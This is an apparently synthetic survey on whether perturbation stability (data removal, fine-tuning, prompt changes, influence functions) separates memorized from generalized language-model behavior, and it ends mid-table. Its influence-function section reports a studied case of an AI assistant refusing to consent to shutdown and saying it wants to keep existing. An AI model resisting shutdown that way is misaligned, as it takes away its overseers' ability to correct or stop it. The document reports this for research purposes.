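# Using perturbation stability to tell memorized from generalized behavior in language models

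## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train the model on an enormous number of examples, and its later behavior can come from those examples in two ways. Training may have stored particular examples or pieces of them, or it may have produced a rule that also covers cases the examples never contained. Knowing which happened would help predict what the model will do on new inputs, but it is hard to tell from its outputs alone.

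In each of the following three examples, a language model responds to a prompt with the right string. Given the opening lines of a common software license, a model will often produce the rest word for word, because the text appeared thousands of times in its training data. Given the words that precede someone's phone number on a web page, it may complete the number, though the number appeared only once. Given two long numbers that nobody has ever added together in writing, it may return the correct sum.

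In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) named part of this range by sorting the exact copies of training text that Pythia, a family of open research models, can produce into three groups. Recitation covers text with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as licenses, liturgy and web-page boilerplate. Recollection covers rarer text that follows no simple template. Reconstruction covers sequences such as a run of rising numbers, which a model can complete perfectly even if they were not in its training data. Addition belongs with reconstruction, though it follows a harder rule.

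The phone number seen once is an extreme case, useful because so little training data supports it. One exposure is usually too few for a model to memorize a string. In an experiment in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a model with 6.9 billion parameters could repeat only about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage after a single exposure, and that was at the peak, with training batches an eighth of the usual size. A string that seems to occur once may also recur inside a single document. For example, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes a page full of web addresses from which the largest GPT-2 model could emit every address that appeared 33 times or more. Short secrets are easier to memorize. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), inserting a planted secret once made it a thousand times likelier than chance in a translation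 network, and four insertions were enough for complete memorization. Models reproduce real phone numbers less readily. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, found that Pythia models of various sizes reproduced roughly 1 to 5 percent of them exactly, while the two largest models reproduced nearly 20 percent of email addresses.

Perturbation stability measures how little a behavior changes when somebody changes the training data or the trained model by a stated amount. One proposal is to use it to tell memorized behavior from generalized behavior. Memorized behavior depends on stored details of particular training examples and does not carry over to new cases, while generalized behavior comes from a learned regularity that does. The hypothesis is that memorized behavior is less stable. The intuition is that a memorized phone number depends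 on the one page that lists it, while thousands of different sums all support the rule for adding. If the hypothesis held, it could help with the harder problem of telling whether a model's refusal of harmful requests is shallow alignment that a little more training would undo.

### What training changes

A model's *weights* are the numbers by which its many small computing units multiply their inputs. They hold what the model has learned. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters (weights, plus some added constants called biases) and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

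*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token of ordinary text and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each batch of predictions. The *loss* measures the prediction error. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the data.

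To lower it, the algorithm needs to know which way to move each weight. The *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

*Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model, using the same steps as pretraining but on other data, usually far less of it. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, for instance by training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses. The weights already encode a great deal when fine-tuning starts, and nothing in the procedure protects that information.

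The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but not how the slope changes as the weights move. That is the job of the *Hessian*, a square table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. If δ is a small change to the weights, g the gradient and H the Hessian, then

loss after the change ≈ loss before + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

At the bottom of a valley, the gradient is close to zero, so the last term largely determines how much a change in the weights raises the loss. The weights can move a long way in a flat direction without raising the loss much, but a small step in a sharply curved direction raises it a lot. Curvature is therefore the natural measure of how easily a change in the weights disturbs a behavior. Each loss has its own Hessian, so the Hessian for a single sentence differs from the one for the whole training set. Nobody computes the full Hessian for a large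 model, because seven billion weights would give about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers use approximations instead, as Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

### Exact copies and new cases

The standard way to find verbatim memorization is *extraction*, in which the tester gives the model a prefix from its training data and checks whether it produces the exact continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if there is a prefix p of length k such that p followed by s occurs in the training data, and the model produces s from p under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with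 those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no result. Newer work often uses the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) counts a continuation as extractable when that probability is high. The threshold is hard to set because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the same procedure on matched text from outside the training data. On Wikipedia passages with ten-token endings, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen endings about 24 percent as often as the ones it had trained on, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictability. A failed extraction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model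 may still store the passage in a form that the prompt does not elicit.

Generalization needs the opposite kind of test, one that uses an unseen test set, meaning questions that the developer kept out of training. Suppose a model trains on 9,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers below 100. A perfect score on those 9,000 could come from a rule for addition or from a lookup table, and only the other 1,000 sums can separate the two. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) make the same point about facts in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research. If the training documents state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X, a model may deduce that A studies at X without any document that says so, so a correct answer alone does not show whether the model memorized the fact or deduced it.

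Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization as the number of bits a trained model saves in encoding a text, beyond what a reference model of the general distribution already saves. In their example, the text gives 2¹⁰⁰ written out in full. A reference model that can do arithmetic can already predict the digits, so little of the saving counts as memorization. Nearly all of the saving would count if the text gave an arbitrary phone number instead.

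Neither test classifies every case cleanly. Merullo and colleagues point to facts such as the capital of France, which a model must store but can express in wording it never saw. Such a fact carries over to new phrasings but not to new countries, so its classification depends on the set of prompts. In this report, a behavior therefore always means a tendency on a stated set of prompts. The labels also don't apply to whole models, because memorization and generalization can occur together. In experiments reported in *Reason to Rote* (2025), a model that had memorized wrong answers in its training data still carried out the general computation on those items.

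### Removing data, training further, changing the prompt

There are two ways to disturb what a model has learned. A *data-removal test* compares a model trained with certain examples to one trained without them, or estimates the difference. For a single record, Hartmann and colleagues reason that if an attack recovers a missing detail from the original model but fails on a copy trained without that record, the original had memorized the detail. An example's counterfactual memorization is the gain from including it in training, averaged over many training runs. A *fine-tuning test* trains the finished model further on other data and records how fast the behavior fades.

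The removal test shows what a behavior came from, and the fine-tuning test shows what can overwrite it. The two can give different results. Deleting the one page that contains a phone number and retraining should remove the number, yet in the original model the number might survive a lot of further training if that training leaves the relevant weights alone. The reverse could be true of addition. Removing any small set of sums would have little effect on the rule, but a short period of fine-tuning on wrong sums might wreck it.

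A stability result has to include the size of the disturbance, as the license example shows. Removing one of thousands of copies from the training data will hardly change the recitation, so a plainly memorized behavior can look stable even though removing every copy should stop it. The smallest set of training examples whose removal would change an output is its *data support*, which can be large for recited text.

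Both tests differ from one that needs less computation and changes only the prompt. *Memorization or Interpolation?* (Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool of this kind called PEARL. It is based on the paper's Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis, which holds that small changes to the input should sharply reduce a model's performance on a passage it has memorized. PEARL flips bits in the binary form of the text, which garbles a few characters, at intensities rising from 0 to 5 percent. The model answers ten times at each level. The score is the largest fall in performance between one level and the next, and a passage that scores above a set threshold counts as memorized.

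One test of PEARL used a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, repeatedly fine-tuned on passages from its own training data to force memorization. By the tenth pass, PEARL flagged more than 20 percent of those passages as memorized, and about 2 percent of comparable outside text. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, it flagged 60 of 100 samples from HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, at a lenient threshold and 23 at a strict one. Those were completion tasks, and when the task was to summarize the same material, PEARL still flagged only six of all the samples it had flagged earlier.

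Later results make the score harder to interpret. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of eight code models, acknowledges that high sensitivity can indicate memorization or a gap in knowledge. *Memory Dial* (2026), which describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize, reports no clear evidence that more pressure made models less robust to altered inputs.

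Prompt tests should also be kept separate for a conceptual reason. Changing a prompt does not change the model's weights, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so the stored material stays the same. A model may fail to recite a poem from a garbled first line even though it still stores the poem intact. PEARL measures how exact the prompt has to be, but a passage that needs a very exact prompt could still survive months of further training.

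### The four combinations

A behavior can be memorized or generalized, and it can stay stable or change under a disturbance, which gives a table with four cells. The examples illustrate what would belong in each cell. Data removal and fine-tuning need separate tables, each stating how much data is removed or how much fine-tuning is done.

| | Fragile under the stated change | Stable under the stated change |
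|---|---|---|
| **Memorized behavior** | A phone number that disappears with its one source page | A license that the model still recites after the change |
| **Generalized behavior** | An addition rule that brief further training wipes out | An addition rule that still works on new sums after the change |

The hypothesis requires the memorized-but-stable and generalized-but-fragile cells to be nearly empty. If many memorized behaviors survive perturbation, survival is no longer evidence that the model learned a rule, and if many generalized behaviors collapse, collapse is no longer evidence of memorization.

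How many memorized behaviors can survive perturbation before the test stops being useful depends on how many generalized ones survive and how common each kind is. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the behaviors tested are generalized, and that 90 percent of the generalized behaviors and 10 percent of the memorized ones survive. Then 90 percent of the survivors are generalized, so survival is good evidence of generalization. If 60 percent of the memorized behaviors survive instead, only 60 percent of the survivors are generalized, which is barely better than the 50 percent before the test. The starting mix matters as much. If only one behavior in ten is generalized, then at the original survival rates a survivor is as likely to be memorized as generalized.

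## Retraining without the data

The most direct data-removal test is to retrain the model without the example and compare the two models. Vitaly Feldman gave this comparison its standard form in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), which deals with classifiers, models that assign a label to each input. In Feldman's definition, a training procedure memorizes an example's label to the extent that training on the example makes the model more likely to get that label right. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from labels to whole documents.

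### Counterfactual memorization

Let A be the training procedure, S a random subset of the training documents, and M(A(S), x) the performance on document x of a model that trained on S. Then

mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over subsets that contain x − average of M(A(S), x) over subsets that omit x

Zhang and colleagues measured performance, M, as per-token accuracy, which is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. A score of 0.5 means that training on the document raised accuracy on it by 50 percentage points.

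The formula uses averages because training is partly random, for instance in the starting weights, and the difference between two runs is much larger than the effect of one document among millions. Training separate models for every document would take far too much compute, so Zhang and colleagues trained one pool of models, each on its own random subset of the data, and reused the pool for every document. They estimated mem(x) as the average accuracy of the models that had trained on x minus the average accuracy of those that had not.

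Suppose the pool has eight models, and a page of phone numbers was in the training data of two. Those two predict 90 and 80 percent of the page's tokens, an average of 85. The other six predict 30, 35, 25, 30, 28 and 32 percent, an average of 30, and most of the tokens they get right are ordinary words. The page's score is the difference, 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. For a page of worked sums, models trained on it might predict 97 percent of the tokens and the others 96 percent, because the models can add, so its score is 0.01.

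The real pools had 400 models for each of three collections (RealNews news articles, C4 web pages and English Wikipedia). Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained for 60 passes over a random 25 percent of 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300.

Text with an unusual form scored highest in RealNews. A press report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a soup recipe and a page mixing English with Arabic each scored 0.58. Reports of particular events scored lower. For example, a story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Two notices about stock options scored near the bottom, at 0.036. They shared a template and differed in little more than the company and the prices. Some of the hardest documents, many of them badly formatted, also scored low, because even models trained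 on them predicted them poorly.

A high score shows that performance on a document depends on training on that document, but not whether that training also helps with new cases. Zhang and colleagues used the same subtraction to measure how much training on one document, x, raises accuracy on another, x′. For most documents outside the training set, no single training document made a noticeable difference. The largest effects occurred between near-copies, such as one article stored under two versions of its web address (0.38) or two sites' printings of the same report about Pope Benedict XVI (0.12).

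### What the average measures

Averaged over all training documents, counterfactual memorization has a simple meaning. The first term becomes the models' average accuracy on documents they trained on, which is their training accuracy. The second becomes their accuracy on documents they never saw. If those documents resemble the test set, this is roughly their test accuracy, so

average memorization ≈ training accuracy − test accuracy

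In Zhang and colleagues' results, the gap is 16 to 17 percentage points in all three collections. On RealNews, for example, the models correctly predicted 47.6 percent of tokens in their training data and 31.1 percent in unseen articles, so the average score there should be about 0.165. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap is an unbiased estimate of average memorization if training and test documents are independent random draws from the same source. This condition can fail, for instance when developers remove duplicates only from the training set.

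If a training procedure is stable, meaning that it produces much the same predictions on an example whether or not that example was in the data, its models must do about as well on new examples as on old ones. But this result describes the procedure as a whole, not individual examples. An average gap of 0.165 could mean that every document gained 16.5 points, or that a sixth of them gained 99 points and the rest nothing. A procedure that ignored its data and always produced the same useless model would have no gap. A small gap therefore cannot show whether a particular completion or refusal depends on a stored example.

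Even the score for a single document averages over many training runs. As Lesci and colleagues point out, it measures how strongly a type of model tends to memorize the document, and a specific model may differ. They propose a way to study one run, borrowed from econometrics, where researchers call it difference-in-differences. It requires copies of the model saved during training. For a batch of documents, the estimate is

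memorization = change in performance on the batch since just before the model trained on it − change in performance on unseen documents over the same period

The second term estimates how much the batch would have improved if the model had not trained on it. If the batch's average log-probability rose by 30 and that of unseen text rose by 20, training on the batch accounts for 10 of the 30. The method assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without that training.

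Lesci and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, using 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones at 96 points in training. They estimated how much each batch was memorized at each later point and called the resulting grid a memorization profile. Larger models memorized more and retained it longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing detectable. Many batches had a clear effect just after the model trained on them but no significant effect by the end of the first pass through the data. The last batches had the strongest effects. These results describe actual models, but they cover groups of documents, so a profile cannot show whether a model has memorized a particular phone number.

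### The trouble with near-copies

Counterfactual memorization misses repeated text. When one copy of the software license is left out of training, the model still learns the text from the other copies, so each copy will score close to zero.

A short calculation shows how fast the score falls. Suppose a text has n identical copies, each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, and one copy is enough to learn the text. A model that misses copy x fails to learn the text only if it also misses the other n − 1 copies, which happens with probability 0.75ⁿ⁻¹. Then

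mem(x) = (accuracy with at least one copy − accuracy with none) × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹

If the gain is 0.55, as it was for the phone page, a text that appears once scores 0.55, one that appears twice scores 0.41, and one that appears eleven times scores 0.03. The score also depends on how much of the data each model trains on. If every model trained on 90 percent of the documents, a single extra copy would cut the score by nine-tenths.

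Measurements are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-copy, and among these the correlation between the number of near-copies and the memorization score was −0.39. Extraction tests show the opposite pattern, since models recite repeated text more readily. Lesci and colleagues explain that measuring extraction amounts to keeping the first term of the formula and assuming that the second is zero. That assumption is reasonable for a long, intricate passage, which no model would produce by chance, but less so for short or simple text.

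Zhang and colleagues intended these low scores, because they wanted to find rare and possibly private details and set aside text that everyone has seen. But the low scores are a serious problem for telling memorization from generalization. The license and the page of sums both score near zero, though a model recites the license and computes the sums. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a rule, although a high score is good evidence of memorization.

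### Removing the examples that matter

Removing all copies of the license at once would reveal that the model had memorized it. But for most behaviors, nobody knows in advance which examples to remove together. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) searched for each prediction's data support, the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes the prediction. Their main experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images. They counted a prediction as changed if models trained without the set misclassified the image on average.

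Testing every possible set is out of the question, so Ilyas and colleagues first built a cheap substitute for retraining. They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the data and recorded each one's margin on each test picture, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. For each test picture they then fitted a simple formula:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training pictures included

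A training picture with a large positive weight helps the classifier get the test picture right. The search removes the pictures with the largest weights, first 10, then 20, then 40 and so on, and retrains each time to find where the margin reaches zero. The final set includes a fifth more pictures as a precaution. Retraining confirmed that removing the set caused a misclassification for over 90 percent of 300 randomly chosen test pictures. The true support can be smaller than this set, because a better search might find a smaller one.

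For about half of the test pictures, the estimated number of training pictures that had to be removed to change the model's answer was 250 or fewer, which is 0.5 percent of the data. For a fifth of the test pictures, it was fewer than 40. Mislabeling training pictures had a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 wrong labels could change the answer for half of the test pictures.

Yet classifiers trained without a random 25,000 pictures still reached about 90 percent accuracy. Stability therefore depends on how the tester chooses which pictures to remove, as well as on how many are removed. It also depends on how good the search is. The best rival method had to remove more than 600 pictures to change the answers that Ilyas and colleagues changed by removing 40, so a tester using it would have judged those predictions far more stable than they were.

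The result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The pictures came from the test set, so they were new to the classifiers, yet many of the correct answers depended on a tiny part of the training data. Some of those answers may be partly memorized and partly generalized, since the training pictures with the largest weights tended to look like the test picture, and a few test pictures had near-copies in the training set.

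Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, ran a similar search on text, using simple linear classifiers for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Instead of training thousands of models, they estimated each training example's effect with influence functions, the subject of the next section. They added examples to the removal set until the estimate predicted a different answer, then retrained without them to check. With word counts as input, they found a set whose removal changed the prediction for 78 percent of film reviews, with an average size of 151 examples, but for only 12 percent of graded essays. Such a set may still exist where the search failed.

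In one case, removing a single training example was enough to flip the prediction. The classifier had wrongly labeled a favorable film review as negative because of one hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs, so the small support revealed a superficial match. Yang and colleagues also found high-confidence predictions that would flip after removing a small part of the training data, so confidence cannot replace the test.

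Data support handles duplicates better than mem(x) does, but its size alone doesn't distinguish memorization from generalization. A recited license and addition might each have a support of thousands of documents, but the license's documents are copies of one text, while addition's contain different sums. A tester should therefore count near-copies as one example or remove every example of a given kind.

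### Removing a whole kind of sentence

Linguists have used retraining to study grammar. In a *filtered-corpus study*, researchers delete every sentence that contains a certain construction, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it still prefers correct uses of the construction to incorrect ones. If it does, and the filter worked, the model cannot be recalling an instance and must have generalized from *indirect evidence*, meaning sentences that lack the construction but carry information about it.

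Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied an odd English pattern in which "a" precedes a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". They found 2,448 examples in a training set of 11.5 million utterances, or 100 million words. A test item counted as correct only if the model ranked the proper phrase above all four of its corrupted versions, so guessing would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Models trained on the full set scored about 70 percent, while those trained without the pattern scored 47 percent.

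Since the filter might have missed some examples, Misra and Mahowald also planted 300 instances of a scrambled pattern in the data to test the effect of such leakage. The results barely changed. To find the source of the remaining ability, they then also removed related phrases, such as "a few days" and sentences that treat a plural amount as singular ("five miles is a long way"). This lowered the probability the models assigned to the unseen pattern more than deleting a large random portion of the data did. Models trained on the pattern with many different adjectives or nouns generally accepted new instances more readily than models trained on a narrower range.

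Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 15 grammatical phenomena. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which has a chapter on this work, reports that filtering had quite a low impact on grammatical judgments in both model types tested. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked what the models had been learning from. They trained models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of the same phenomena, they used influence functions to pick the 60,000 most helpful sentences without that phenomenon.

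Removing those sentences and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 comparable random ones, for every phenomenon and all five starting models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. For the five phenomena common enough to allow the comparison, removing the indirect evidence also reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon had little effect on the others, with a median loss of 0.3 points.

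These results show why a fall in accuracy after data removal does not prove memorization. The test sentences were new and the removed sentences did not contain the construction, but the behavior still weakened because learned regularities also depend on supporting data. Dai and colleagues suggest using the size of the loss as a sign of hidden fragility. For example, their models scored 82 percent on one phenomenon involving the word "only", but lost 42 points more than with random removal. In general, accuracy fell most on the phenomena that models had learned least well.

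Other experiments have found much less generalization from indirect evidence. For *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, up to 100 times each, and tested what small models learned about those words. After training on "*wug* has devoted herself", a model should prefer that sentence to the version with "himself". The models learned from sentences identical to the test sentence. For some phenomena they failed to learn from sentences with the same structure but different words, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped. The task differs somewhat from the one in the filtering studies, because the model must learn a property of a new word from a few dozen sentences, whereas a filtered model can draw on related grammar throughout its training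 data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Under the Influence*, the largest filtered-corpus study of grammar so far. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing four grammatical phenomena from the data one at a time. In the models trained on 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy in the largest run dropped from 86 to 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

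The results may conflict with the earlier studies partly because Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose phenomena that seemed to depend on specific examples, such as a small set of words. Scale may also matter, because the losses from filtering generally grew with the amount of training data. With 68 million tokens, the full model scored only 58 percent on reflexives such as "himself", and filtering raised its score slightly. When a model has barely learned a behavior, filtering can't lower its score much, so a stable score is weak evidence of generalization.

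Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same test on facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, from 18.8 to 15.1 percent of the 601 facts that the training data mentioned often enough. This drop is surprisingly small, because no rule yields the name of a capital and so accuracy should fall more on facts than on grammar.

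The small net change makes factual recall look stable, but many individual facts changed. The full model recalled about 113 of those facts. The filtered model failed to recall 52 of them, nearly half, but recalled about 30 that the full model had not. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to the test's multiple-choice format, in which removing "Warsaw" also removes a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Some of the losses and gains may also be due to chance, since there was only one training run per condition.

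### Does the definition depend on too much?

Morris and colleagues, who measure memorization by the bits a model saves in encoding a text, object to definitions based on stability. They want a measure that depends only on the finished model and the text, because these are often all an investigator has. Feldman's definition also depends on the learning algorithm. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, is used to approximate stability, and they argue that its results depend on both the algorithm and the distribution of the data.

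Zhang and colleagues found that memorization scores rose as training went on, so the same document can count as barely memorized after five passes and heavily memorized after sixty. A document's score also depends on the rest of the training data, as the near-copies show.

Morris and colleagues also object that Feldman's definition covers only the link between an input and its label. The extension to language models does not have this limit, because it measures how well a model predicts the text itself. The broader objection also applies in part to their own measure, which compares the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. If the reference model could not do arithmetic, the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ would count as memorized. Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorization as a case of their definition in which the reference is another model of the same family.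 Both approaches therefore need a baseline for what a model would know without the example, but they get it from different sources.

Whether the dependence is a fault also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know where a behavior came from is asking about training, so the answer should change if the training changes. The objection is much stronger for someone who has only a finished model and wants to know what it contains. Retraining gives that person other models to study, which may not share the original's quirks. It also takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues needed 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check their results, even though their models were roughly a hundredth the size of a seven-billion-parameter one.

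## Estimating removal with influence functions

Retraining a large model to test the removal of each example would take too much compute, so researchers often estimate the result from a single trained model. An *influence function* estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. It needs only gradients and the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to robust statistics in the 1970s, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since 2017.

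### From one example to one output

Suppose training has found the weights θ* with the lowest average loss J(θ) over N examples. To make one example z count slightly more, add ε times its loss L(z, θ):

new objective = J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 1/N, the objective includes a second copy of z. With ε = −1/N, z drops out.

The next step is to find how far the best weights move. At θ*, the gradient of J is zero. After a small move δ it is about Hδ, because the Hessian H records how the gradient changes as the weights move. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole objective must again be zero. If g is the gradient of the loss on z, then

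Hδ + εg ≈ 0, so δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, makes the move small in sharply curved directions and large in flat ones.

Finally, let f be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a completion, and let ∇f be its gradient. Then

change in f ≈ ∇fᵀδ ≈ ε × (−∇fᵀH⁻¹g)

The expression in brackets is the influence of z on f. If it is positive, adding a copy of z raises f and removing z lowers it.

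If a model has a single weight and 1,000 training examples, the curvature is 2, and the gradient of the loss on z is 4, then removing z raises the weight by 0.001 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.002. If f, the completion's log-probability, falls by 50 for each unit the weight rises, it drops by 0.1, which makes the completion about 10 percent less likely. With a curvature of 20, the completion would become only about 1 percent less likely, because the loss on the other examples would rise more steeply as the weight moved.

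A tester can compute ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once for an output and then multiply it by each training example's gradient, so one trained model is enough to rank millions of examples.

### What the formula really estimates

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. But a neural network's loss has many equally good minima and many flat directions, which make H non-invertible, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

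In practice, researchers replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which approximates H by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights and has no negative curvature. They also add a small positive number λ, called *damping*, to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees that the matrix can be inverted.

Bae and colleagues found that such estimates agreed well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier, but poorly for neural networks. Three differences explained most of the mismatch. Retraining from a random start can end at a different minimum, damping penalizes movement away from the trained weights, and retraining a model that had stopped early also adds the effect of longer training. The errors from using a linear approximation and from approximately inverting the matrix were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

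Bae and colleagues therefore concluded that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. What they estimate is the *proximal Bregman response function*, the weights that minimize

change in predictions on the training data + ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × (distance the weights move)²

As *Steering by Influence* (2026) also explains, the formula with G and damping is the exact influence for this objective. The formula describes a process that starts from the finished model and keeps its predictions and weights close to their original values. Bae and colleagues compare the effect of damping to that of taking only a limited number of gradient descent steps from the trained weights.

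Influence functions therefore fall somewhere between the two tests of stability. They are meant to estimate the effect of removing data, but they describe something closer to a brief period of further training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect the method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. If an addition rule formed only because of certain early examples, the finished model could show little sign of that dependence.

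### Making the curvature affordable

Even one layer's share of G is too big to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its table of curvature has 10¹² entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks the table with two assumptions. It treats the layers as independent of each other. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient at one of its outputs, and K-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently. Then

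G for one layer ≈ A ⊗ S

where A records how the inputs vary together, S does the same for the output gradients, and ⊗ (the Kronecker product) multiplies each entry of A by the whole of S. In the example, A and S have a million entries each, and a computer can invert them separately.

The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but measures the curvature along each one from the model's gradients. Damping then just adds λ to each of these values. (K-FAC also has a use in editing weights, which comes up in the section on why general solutions might be sturdier.)

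Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million. On a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function about as well as an older iterative method that takes far longer for many outputs. They did not compare EK-FAC with retraining, which would have taken too much compute. Computing a gradient for every training sequence would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so they scanned a sample of at least 10 million sequences and probably missed some influential ones.

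### Copying and abstraction

Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that solves a math problem or begs a user not to shut it down is repeating passages from its training data or combining what it has learned in new ways. They reasoned that the most influential training sequences could help show which. The idea that patterns of influence separate copying from abstraction comes from this reasoning.

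One query came from a conversation in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would like to continue existing and learning. In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of tokens with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America used to "existing" without a bishop nearby, and another was about an Israeli government that had no right to "continue existing".

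In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few tokens with the exchange but had a common theme of survival or farewell. The highest-ranked was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a crew prepares to abandon Hal, a lonely computer that wants them to stay. In the next, a man dying of thirst in a desert encounters a snake.

Other queries showed the same change with model size. For a word problem about a girl who sells clips, one influential sequence for the small model came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up an elevator, while one for the large model worked out how many friends each of four girls has. In the smallest model, English sequences had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown exchange, but their influence grew with model size.

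The large model's generalization was still surprisingly sensitive to the order of phrases. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", training text had a significant influence only if a phrase like the prompt came before the name George Washington. Text with the reverse order had near-zero influence.

The shutdown result has two limitations. Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, all smaller than the assistant that wrote the replies, so the scores measure influence on the probability those models assign to the replies and may not explain why the assistant produced them. They also left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether such sequences reflected errors in the method or real surface-level influence.

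### Do a few influential examples mean memorization?

If a phone number depends on one page and addition on thousands of sums, it seems reasonable to infer that a behavior with only a few influential examples is memorized. In the 22-billion-parameter model, influence was concentrated, but not in just a few examples. The top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. Because the scan covered millions of sequences, that 1 percent still included tens of thousands, and no single one dominated.

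Grosse and colleagues scaled the scores so that a score of 1 means one more copy of a sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, making the completion about 2.7 times as likely. They plotted the scores for eight queries on the largest model, and scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They concluded that the completions drew on many examples.

They also ran the analysis on six famous passages that the assistant could recite, so the inference can be tested on plainly memorized text. The table compares two of these passages with two new pieces the assistant wrote.

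| Completion | Model | Score of a leading sequence | What the sequence shares with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the Gettysburg Address (memorized) | 52 billion | 0.452 | The same passage |
| The end of Tolstoy's line about happy families (memorized) | 52 billion | 0.009 | The same sentence |
| Advice against trading harmlessness for helpfulness (new) | 52 billion | 0.126 | The topic of AI design |
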